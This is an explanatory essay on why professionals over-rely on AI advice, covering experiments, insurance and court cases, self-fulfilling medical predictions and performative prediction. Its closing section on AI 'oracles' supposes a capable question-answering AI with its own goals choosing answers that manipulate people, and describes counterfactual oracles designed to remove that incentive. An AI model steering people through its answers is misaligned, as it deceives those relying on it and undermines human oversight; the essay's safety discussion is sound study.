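Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 CVs for a software job and judged only the candidates' mathematical ability, which the researcher knew from an international skills survey. Each recruiter had a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and knew which. Those with better AI spent less time on each CV, were more likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically, and judged the candidates less accurately than those with weaker AI.

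Experienced recruiters were mainly responsible for this result. They improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues with higher-quality AI, so the confidence to overrule an AI is useful only when the AI is wrong often enough.

These experiments are hard to apply to current tools because they exposed professionals to more errors than newer models make. The doctors in Pakistan received errors in half of their cases, and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment received them in 30% of the later images. People who see that many mistakes have good reason to stay alert. With newer models, professionals will probably catch a smaller share of the errors, although fewer patients will receive wrong advice in the first place.

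### Warnings from other models

If professionals can't check everything, a system could show them what to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan. They had 72 doctors with AI training work through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases.

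Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families. Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

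The gain is about half as large as the loss in the first trial, although the model and the doctors were different. It is also uncertain, since the true effect could be barely more than one point. This trial had 72 participants, but Lahore University of Management Sciences had planned for 50 when it registered the trial. Because the doctors received both cues together, we can't tell which one helped. The rating of each case seems more likely to have helped, since a general accuracy figure has the same weakness as a general disclaimer.

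The study may have made the rating look more useful than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers planted the mistakes in ChatGPT's answers and there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. Models trained on similar data may share some of the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. They would then give a wrong answer a green light, and a doctor might check it less carefully than if there were no light.

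If three other models flag an answer as doubtful, the developer could also have ChatGPT reconsider it before the doctor sees it. The warning light would still be useful when the models continue to disagree, and a doctor is more likely to have time for those cases than for every case.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce anchoring is to make people commit to their own judgement first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two designs that made people wait for the AI's recommendation or ask to see it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

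Professionals who make their own judgment before seeing an AI's advice may reject good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record provisional findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Spitzer and colleagues cite similar research on diagnostic software, which found that suggestions improved accuracy if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards.

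Making a judgement before seeing the advice does not guarantee independence either. People in Bo's experiment answered the logic questions first and still often followed GPT-4o's advice when it was wrong. The medical students in Kıyak's trial also answered first, but they seldom changed their answers. They had studied the subject and could defend their answers, while many people who struggle with a difficult logic puzzle know that they are guessing. Answering first probably works best for people who already have good reasons for their judgement.

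Some people also defer to the AI after making their own assessment. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their assessments of mammograms on a second look with AI. When they changed the rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An AI can therefore make a doctor more confident in a mistake by agreeing with it.

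The extra time needed to judge cases first depends on what the AI is for. Fogliato's radiologists took no longer when they had to record their findings first, probably because they had to study each X-ray anyway. Judging first adds much more time when people use AI to avoid doing the work themselves. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter with a 94% accurate AI checks 12 cases in 100 and makes about two wrong decisions. Making the recruiter judge every case first would add 88 checks to prevent those errors, or about 39 for each error.

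Doctors in the first Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. If an independent diagnosis took that long, preventing one error would take about eight hours of a doctor's time. That is reasonable if it prevents a death, but too long if it only prevents an unnecessary blood test. A hospital could reduce the time by requiring doctors to make their own diagnosis first only where a mistake would be dangerous or where other models give a different recommendation.

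## Why is advice hard to refuse inside institutions?

In most experiments on AI advice, professionals are not accountable to anyone for their choices. At work, their employer decides how many cases they handle, how to measure their performance and what happens if they disagree with the software. These policies can turn advice into a decision without any change to the software, even though a person signs off on every case.

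### Caseload, targets, reasons and blame

Suppose a reviewer works 480 minutes a day and needs 20 minutes to check a recommendation properly but only 4 to accept it. If the reviewer has to finish *N* cases a day, the number they have time to check is

$$x = \frac{480 - 4N}{20 - 4}$$

| Cases per day | Cases the reviewer can check | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 100% |
| 60 | 15 | 25% |
| 90 | 7.5 | 8% |
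| 120 | 0 | 0% |

At 120 cases a day, the reviewer still signs every decision but cannot check any of them, so wrong advice takes effect as it would in an autonomous system. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, describes a more extreme case alleged in an American lawsuit, in which a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches at about one a second (Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

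Targets can discourage staff from disagreeing with software even when they have time to check its advice. If a manager measures how closely staff follow the software's predictions, every override counts against them, including the correct ones.

Rules about reasons and blame also matter. Many organisations ask staff to write a justification only when they depart from the software's recommendation, and blame them personally if the departure turns out badly. Let *q* be the employee's own estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, *F* the penalty for following wrong advice, *O* the penalty for overriding right advice, and *E* the effort of justifying an override. The employee is better off overriding only if

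$$q > \frac{O + E}{F + O}$$

Suppose an employee faces the same penalty for following wrong advice as for overriding correct advice, and overriding requires no paperwork. The employee should then override whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. If the paperwork is 40% as burdensome as the penalty, they should override only when they are more than 70% sure the advice is wrong. If the employer also punishes a wrong override four times as heavily as following wrong advice, that threshold rises to 88%. An employee who is 80% sure the advice is wrong will then follow it anyway, so training them to spot errors would achieve little.

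An organisation can have good reasons for rules on rejecting advice. People often reject accurate advice, two employees may treat identical cases differently, and written reasons let a manager see why an employee rejected the advice. The rules become a problem when they make it hard to reject advice that is wrong.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

The best-known dispute about these pressures concerns nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. NaviHealth manages care after hospital for patients in Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to public Medicare insurance for older Americans. Many of these patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy while they recover. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things,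 how many days the patient will stay in the facility.

UnitedHealth says nH Predict has no role in refusing coverage. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers call the program a "care support tool" that helps staff plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals) can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors. According to the company, only these doctors deny coverage, without relying on nH Predict. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is "used as a guide" to the help a patient may need (Becker's' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery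 in AI coverage denial case*).

The same court document describes how the tool could still affect coverage. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility, although the company says the schedule depends on their clinical judgement. At the review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a doctor, who may end it. A prediction can therefore influence when someone first considers ending a patient's coverage, even if the doctor who decides never sees the prediction.

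One early case fits this pattern. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, had a shattered shoulder, and the algorithm predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, according to an article by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, the opening of which appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth. A single match like this can also be a coincidence, or can mean that the prediction was right.

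Ross and Herman reported in STAT in 2023 that UnitedHealth's naviHealth had set a target of keeping stays overall within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted, and that employees who departed from the predictions could lose their jobs (Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*). For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Because the target was an overall one, a short stay could offset a long one. But a coordinator who thought most of a month's patients needed extra time would miss the target, even if the clinical reasons were sound.

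These reports rest on internal documents and employees' accounts, and UnitedHealth disputes what they imply. If the reports are accurate, nH Predict could officially remain a guide while staff had strong reasons to treat its estimate as a limit. The company's description is compatible with this, because it explains who is allowed to deny coverage, while STAT's reporting concerns the pressure on people who decide whether a case reaches that stage.

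### Rising denials at UnitedHealthcare

Denials rose sharply while UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, was adopting automated tools. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports how often the insurer initially refused requests for prior authorisation of care after a hospital stay. Prior authorisation is the insurer's agreement to pay before the patient enters a facility.

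| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All prior authorisation requests | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All facilities for care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The increase for skilled nursing facilities came as naviHealth took over more of the work, and 2022 was its first full year managing these requests for UnitedHealthcare. That timing doesn't show that software caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, and that a 2022 presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise. According to the presentation's notes, a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital.

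Later figures partly support the company. UnitedHealth states that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, but UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was 12.9% in June 2024, about the same as in 2022. If nH Predict had been the main cause of the admission denials, the rate should have fallen when staff stopped using it, unless they kept their earlier habits. The insurer's criteria, training and incentives are more likely causes, and they would still shape decisions if the company withdrew the software.

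The Senate staff found clearer evidence about another tool, a model UnitedHealthcare tested in 2021. It approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to people for review. Minutes of an internal committee recorded "faster handle times" and more denials. Clinicians still decided whether to deny a request, but they did so more often when they used the model. According to the minutes, these clinicians were finding evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, and some of the extra denials may have been correct. But a tool that draws attention mainly to reasons for refusal could produce the same result, and the minutes do not give enough information to determine which explanation is right.

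### What the appeals figures measure

The claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time comes from the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the families of two patients filed against UnitedHealth. Potter explains that the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed, not how often the algorithm mispredicted a patient's recovery. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

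The 0.2% appeal rate describes these patients even less reliably. Healthcare Dive attributes it to a KFF analysis of 2021 denials, but KFF's published figure of that size covers plans sold through the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace, which mostly serves people under 65. For Medicare Advantage, Potter cites an appeal rate of about 12% in 2023.

The inspector general of the US health department published better figures in June 2026. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) covers June 2024 requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite the insurer's reversal rate from that review.

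| Denials counted | Appealed | Reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged in the complaint | 0.2% | 90% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 | 12% | More than 80% |
| Nursing facility admissions, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| The same, denials issued by naviHealth | – | 97% |
| The same, UnitedHealthcare | – | 99.7% |

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate among appeals probably overstates the share of all denials that were wrong. Of every 100 denials in the 19 insurers' figures, patients or their doctors appealed 18, and the insurers reversed about 17. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be almost anywhere between 17%, if every unappealed denial was correct, and 95%, if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. Some reversals may also follow new medical evidence, so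 the first decision could have been reasonable given the information available.

The 2024 figures concern admissions, and UnitedHealth says staff had stopped using nH Predict for admissions a year earlier, so none of the figures measures the tool's accuracy. The lawsuit is mainly about decisions to end a stay that has already begun.

The figures do show that internal review failed often. A person had supposedly considered each case before the denial, but the insurers reversed nearly every denial that someone appealed. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and was also concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. The appeals process shifted much of the work of catching errors from the insurers' staff to patients who had just left hospital, and most of them did not appeal.

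### The lawsuit in 2026

Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith.

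The remaining claims depend on a promise in UnitedHealthcare's documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. A court could therefore find that the company broke its contract without deciding whether any patient needed a longer stay. It could also find that doctors did make the decisions, even if some were medically wrong. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included human review that they did not receive (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

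The case may reveal more about how naviHealth treated its staff. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. It does not have to disclose the program's source code, but the personnel records are probably more useful for judging whether staff were free to disagree.

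The court has deferred deciding whether nH Predict determined coverage, and it has not yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent all affected members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to request permission. The exchange of factual evidence closes in March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. UnitedHealth has tried to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the company raised it more than a year too late. UnitedHealth filed a revised answer to their complaint on 4 September.

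In their July letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine recommendations, even though the companies insisted that people made all final denials. They asked UnitedHealthcare how many doctors review these requests and what it has done since October 2025 to stop software from unduly influencing those doctors.

### Judges and risk scores

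US criminal courts provide the best evidence on whether officials defer to scores, because researchers can compare judges' decisions with the software's recommendations across many thousands of cases. The software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime.

The leading legal case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the rating violated his right to due process, partly because the program's maker kept the method secret.

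The court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Finally, the court required every report containing a score to include written warnings to judges, among them that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority defendants.

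These rules reverse the usual burden of explanation, because a judge has to justify a sentence on grounds other than the score. But it is hard to tell whether a judge who has seen a high score has set it aside. In Loomis's case, the judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without it. Participants in Krügel's experiments also said they would have made the same judgment without ChatGPT's moral advice, and many of them were mistaken. Like other general disclaimers, the written warning doesn't identify which scores are wrong.

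Judges often depart from the scores' recommendations, however. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011 and told judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail unless the judge gave a reason not to. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) examines more than a million cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without cash bail, but only about 29% were released this way at the first bail decision. The law initially changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

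Blame may help explain why the duty to give reasons did not stop judges from overriding the software. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, while few people notice when a judge detains someone who would have been harmless. For a judge concerned about blame, *F* is much larger than *O* when the software recommends release, so even a small doubt can justify an override.

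A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation with the score. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges could point to the recommendation if a release went wrong. The same official may therefore follow some advice and reject other advice for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy.

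In 2002, Virginia introduced risk scores statewide for sentencing non-violent offenders, to keep the lowest-risk 25% of those bound for prison out of it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

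Many of the judges' departures came from leniency toward young defendants. The software gave young people higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges continued to treat youth as grounds for leniency, as they traditionally have, because they consider young people less blameworthy. These departures look like errors when measured against the software's goal of preventing crime, but they may be right for a judge who also has to decide what punishment someone deserves.

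The strongest test comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see a score called the Public Safety Assessment at a defendant's first hearing. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that, across 1,891 cases, showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, but the evidence was weak.

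A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025), compared the software's recommendations with the judge's choices between cash bail and release on a signature. The two matched in about 76% of cases when the judge saw the recommendation and about 70% when the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's bail decisions significantly more accurate, and following it in every case would have made them worse.

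These studies count against the idea that officials automatically follow a score, but they are less useful for predicting how insurance staff behave. Judges have legal independence, have no target for how often they agree with the score, and were making these decisions long before the software was introduced. A coordinator whose manager tracks their results has much less freedom to ignore a prediction.

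### What override rates can show

People often cite low override rates as proof that human review is a formality. One of the lowest comes from Poland, where employment offices began using a computer program in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to research by Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. They attribute this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the program was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that its legal basis was inadequate.

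Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner is in danger of further attacks. The rating affects how much protection she receives. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95% of cases.

| System | People kept the software's result |
|---|---|
| Polish profiling of the unemployed | 99.4% |
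| VioGén | About 95% |
| Dane County, judge saw the recommendation | About 76% |
| Dane County, judge did not see it | About 70% |

The last row shows why the first two rows are hard to interpret. Without knowing what Polish clerks or Spanish officers would have decided alone, we can't tell how much of their agreement was deference. If VioGén were right 95% of the time and officers corrected every mistake, they would also keep its rating in 95% of cases. Officers who changed 5% of ratings at random would produce the same figure.

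The rules for overriding differ too. Spanish officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so the 5% includes no cases in which they thought the rating was too high. In Poland, staff could also disagree without a formal override. Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, who studied the employment offices, describe staff who influenced the answers entered into the program to get the profile they thought was suitable. A clerk who did this would appear in the statistics as having accepted the result.

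Deference is still the more plausible explanation for most of the Polish figure. If the clerks caught every error with so few changes, the program must have placed more than 99% of people correctly. That would be remarkable for a program predicting employability from 24 pieces of information, and the clerks' own explanations point to pressure and lack of time.

The evidence on VioGén is more ambiguous. In 2024, the *New York Times* reported that officials had reviewed the killings of 98 women whom the system had assessed, and that it had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. A low rating therefore did not guarantee safety. But these figures don't show how accurate the system was overall, because that depends on how many women with the same ratings were never attacked again. They also don't show that officers working alone would have recognised the danger.

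The time people spend on each case can be better evidence than the override rate. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. An anonymous Israeli intelligence source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The military denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't verify either account. If the reported times are accurate, the reviewers could have confirmed little more than the target's sex.

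### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

The clearest evidence that staff can resist wrong advice at work comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates a family's risk from county records. They must investigate reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

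For part of this time, a technical fault led the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) work out what the scores should have been and report that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when disagreeing with it required a supervisor's approval. Staff still followed some of the wrong scores.

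This tests oversight better than an override rate does, because it separates wrong advice from right advice in real cases. It is also more realistic than the experiments in which researchers planted errors, since nobody planned these mistakes or knew that anyone would study them. The study shows that staff noticed when a score did not fit, but it can't show that they made the best decision for each child.

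They had good information for judging the score, because the caller had just told them what was happening to the child, which the score did not take into account, and they could look up the family's history themselves. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that their judgement also reduced racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9 percentage points with staff making the decisions, and would have been 20 if the county had relied on the score alone.

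But naviHealth's coordinators, who were licensed professionals, also had independent information from the records they collected at the facility and from speaking to patients and families. If STAT's account is right, they lacked the freedom to act on what they knew. Allegheny's staff faced some of this pressure too. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed them for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* and found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how much staff relied on the score.

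## Can accurate advice do harm?

Staff with the time and freedom to check advice, like those on the Allegheny hotline, can sometimes catch errors. But even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision. When people act on a forecast, they change the outcome they later use to judge it, so a harmful forecast can look correct.

Suppose a hospital has always given a demanding treatment to everyone with a certain illness. A model trained on its records flags 100 patients as unlikely to survive. Of these, 40 would live with treatment and 10 without it. The doctors withhold the treatment to spare these patients its side effects, and 90 die. The forecast now appears to have been right for 90 of the 100 patients, but 30 of those who died would have lived with treatment.

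Nobody can tell from the records which 30 patients these were, because the other 60 would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it only changes how the outcome comes about. In both cases, the records show a poor prognosis followed by a death. The doctors were free to reject the prognosis, but each death gives them more reason to trust the next prognosis.

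### How a harmful model can look accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen. They consider a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted chance of some outcome is above a threshold. They measure accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

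They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They call it harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. A model is both self-fulfilling and harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone, the treatment helps every group, and doctors now withhold it from patients the model predicts will do badly. Those patients do worse while the others do as well as before, so the gap between the groups widens and the model's AUC rises.

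The next table adds 100 patients with a good forecast to the illustration. The hospital treats them throughout, and 80 survive.

| | Everyone treated | Flagged patients not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Survivors among 100 other patients | 80 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

A manager who saw only the last row would think the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they don't get the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation and the treatment would have helped them.

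A rising AUC can also be good news, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

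The last row describes a model that identifies people at risk of a heart attack so that doctors can give them preventive drugs. If the drugs work, fewer of these people have heart attacks and the model looks less accurate. A hospital that judged it by its AUC might therefore withdraw a model that was saving lives.

These results come from proofs and simulations, not patient data, and they assume that the model divides patients into two groups. They show that harm can stay hidden even when treatment effects are not extreme, but they don't show how often this happens.

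### Deaths that confirm the forecast

Doctors' own forecasts already cause this problem in intensive care. When doctors expect a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest not to recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* accepts that this decision can be reasonable, but points out that if the forecast was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

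Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review the deaths of 1,431 cardiac arrest patients at one American centre. In 867 cases, doctors had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor recovery. The other patients had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

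At least one expert put that chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, and all the experts on the case did so in 15.9%. But 1% is a low threshold. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, and all the experts on the case did so in only 18 of the 1,431. The study therefore suggests only that a few of these patients might have recovered. If a model were trained on the records, every death would still count as evidence that similar patients can't survive.

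A forecast can also become outdated without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. ECMO uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the technology improves, some of these patients might benefit, but the hospital will not find out because it never gives them ECMO.

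### Data that would reveal the harm

In the illustration, the hospital's one early clue would be that only 10% of flagged patients survived, when the model had given them a 40% chance. The model had lost its calibration, meaning that its predicted percentages no longer matched the results, even though it ranked patients better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, their use of it has not changed any group's outcomes. They also note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, which the AUC measures.

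This clue can mislead, since survival might have fallen because the newer patients were sicker. It also disappears if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, because the model will then correctly predict that 10% of flagged patients will survive.

Randomly varying the treatment would give a clearer answer. If the hospital treated 50 of the 100 flagged patients, chosen at random, about 20 of them would survive, compared with five of the other 50. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This would measure the combined effect of the model and doctors' responses to it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction for studies that rely on existing records. Researchers need to know more than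 whether a hospital used a model, because doctors may change its recommendations and patients may not receive the treatment their doctors intended.

Limiting a system to advice can help produce this evidence. Suppose doctors ignored the forecast and treated 30 of the 100 flagged patients, regardless of how ill they seemed. Twelve of the 30 would live instead of three, and the hospital could see that treated patients did much better. An autonomous system that always withheld treatment would leave nothing to compare. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. But doctors often overrule a forecast because a patient looks stronger than the model predicts, so some of the difference in survival would come from their choice of patients, and an analysis would have to allow for that.

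### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence their own outcomes. In the paper's example, a bank decides that a borrower is risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Let *θ* stand for the settings that determine a model's predictions, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that results when people use the model, and *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) for its error on a case *Z*. A model is performatively stable if

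$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if no other available model has a lower average error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. The hospital's retrained model is stable because it predicts 10% survival, the doctors withhold treatment and 10% survive. The definition depends only on prediction error, so the hospital's model meets it even though 30 more people could have lived with treatment.

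A stable model may not be the most accurate one either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecast is 50%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by 2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, because the event then happens 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% is exaggerated, because the event then happens only 77% of the time. But its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188), because the event has become more predictable.

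A later review, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), distinguishes two ways a model can reduce its error, by finding real patterns (learning) or by making people more predictable (steering). A company that keeps whichever model proves most accurate after release may therefore reward steering without intending to. Comparing forecasts with outcomes may not reveal this steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events and still make forecasts that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

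### Would a very capable system be safe if it only answered questions?

AI safety researchers asked a version of this question long before chatbots. They used the term "oracle" for an AI that acts only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. If it had its own goals, it could choose answers that led people to act in ways that served those goals.

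Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute, which worked on AI safety, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes better than he can but has no goal that it tries to achieve in the world. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that it had not yet answered this point clearly in writing.

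Critics replied that a tool still needs some measure of what makes a plan good, and that a flawed measure produces bad plans no matter who carries them out. A driver can usually see that a route leads into a lake, but people may be unable to judge a plan for a national economy. Predictions like those in Google Maps can also change the traffic they predict, and traffic predictions are among Perdomo's examples of this effect.

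Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the reward for manipulation. Their counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains the mechanism. Occasionally, a separate part of the system hides the answer from everyone. The oracle receives a score only in those cases, once the outcome is known. Its expected score for an answer *a* about an outcome *Y* is

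$$P(\text{hidden}) \times \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(a, Y) \mid \text{nobody reads } a\,]$$

where *S* measures how well the answer matched the outcome. An answer that changes people's behaviour earns nothing extra, because the oracle is scored only when nobody has seen it. This suits questions about dangers, where people want to know what will happen if nobody acts on the warning.

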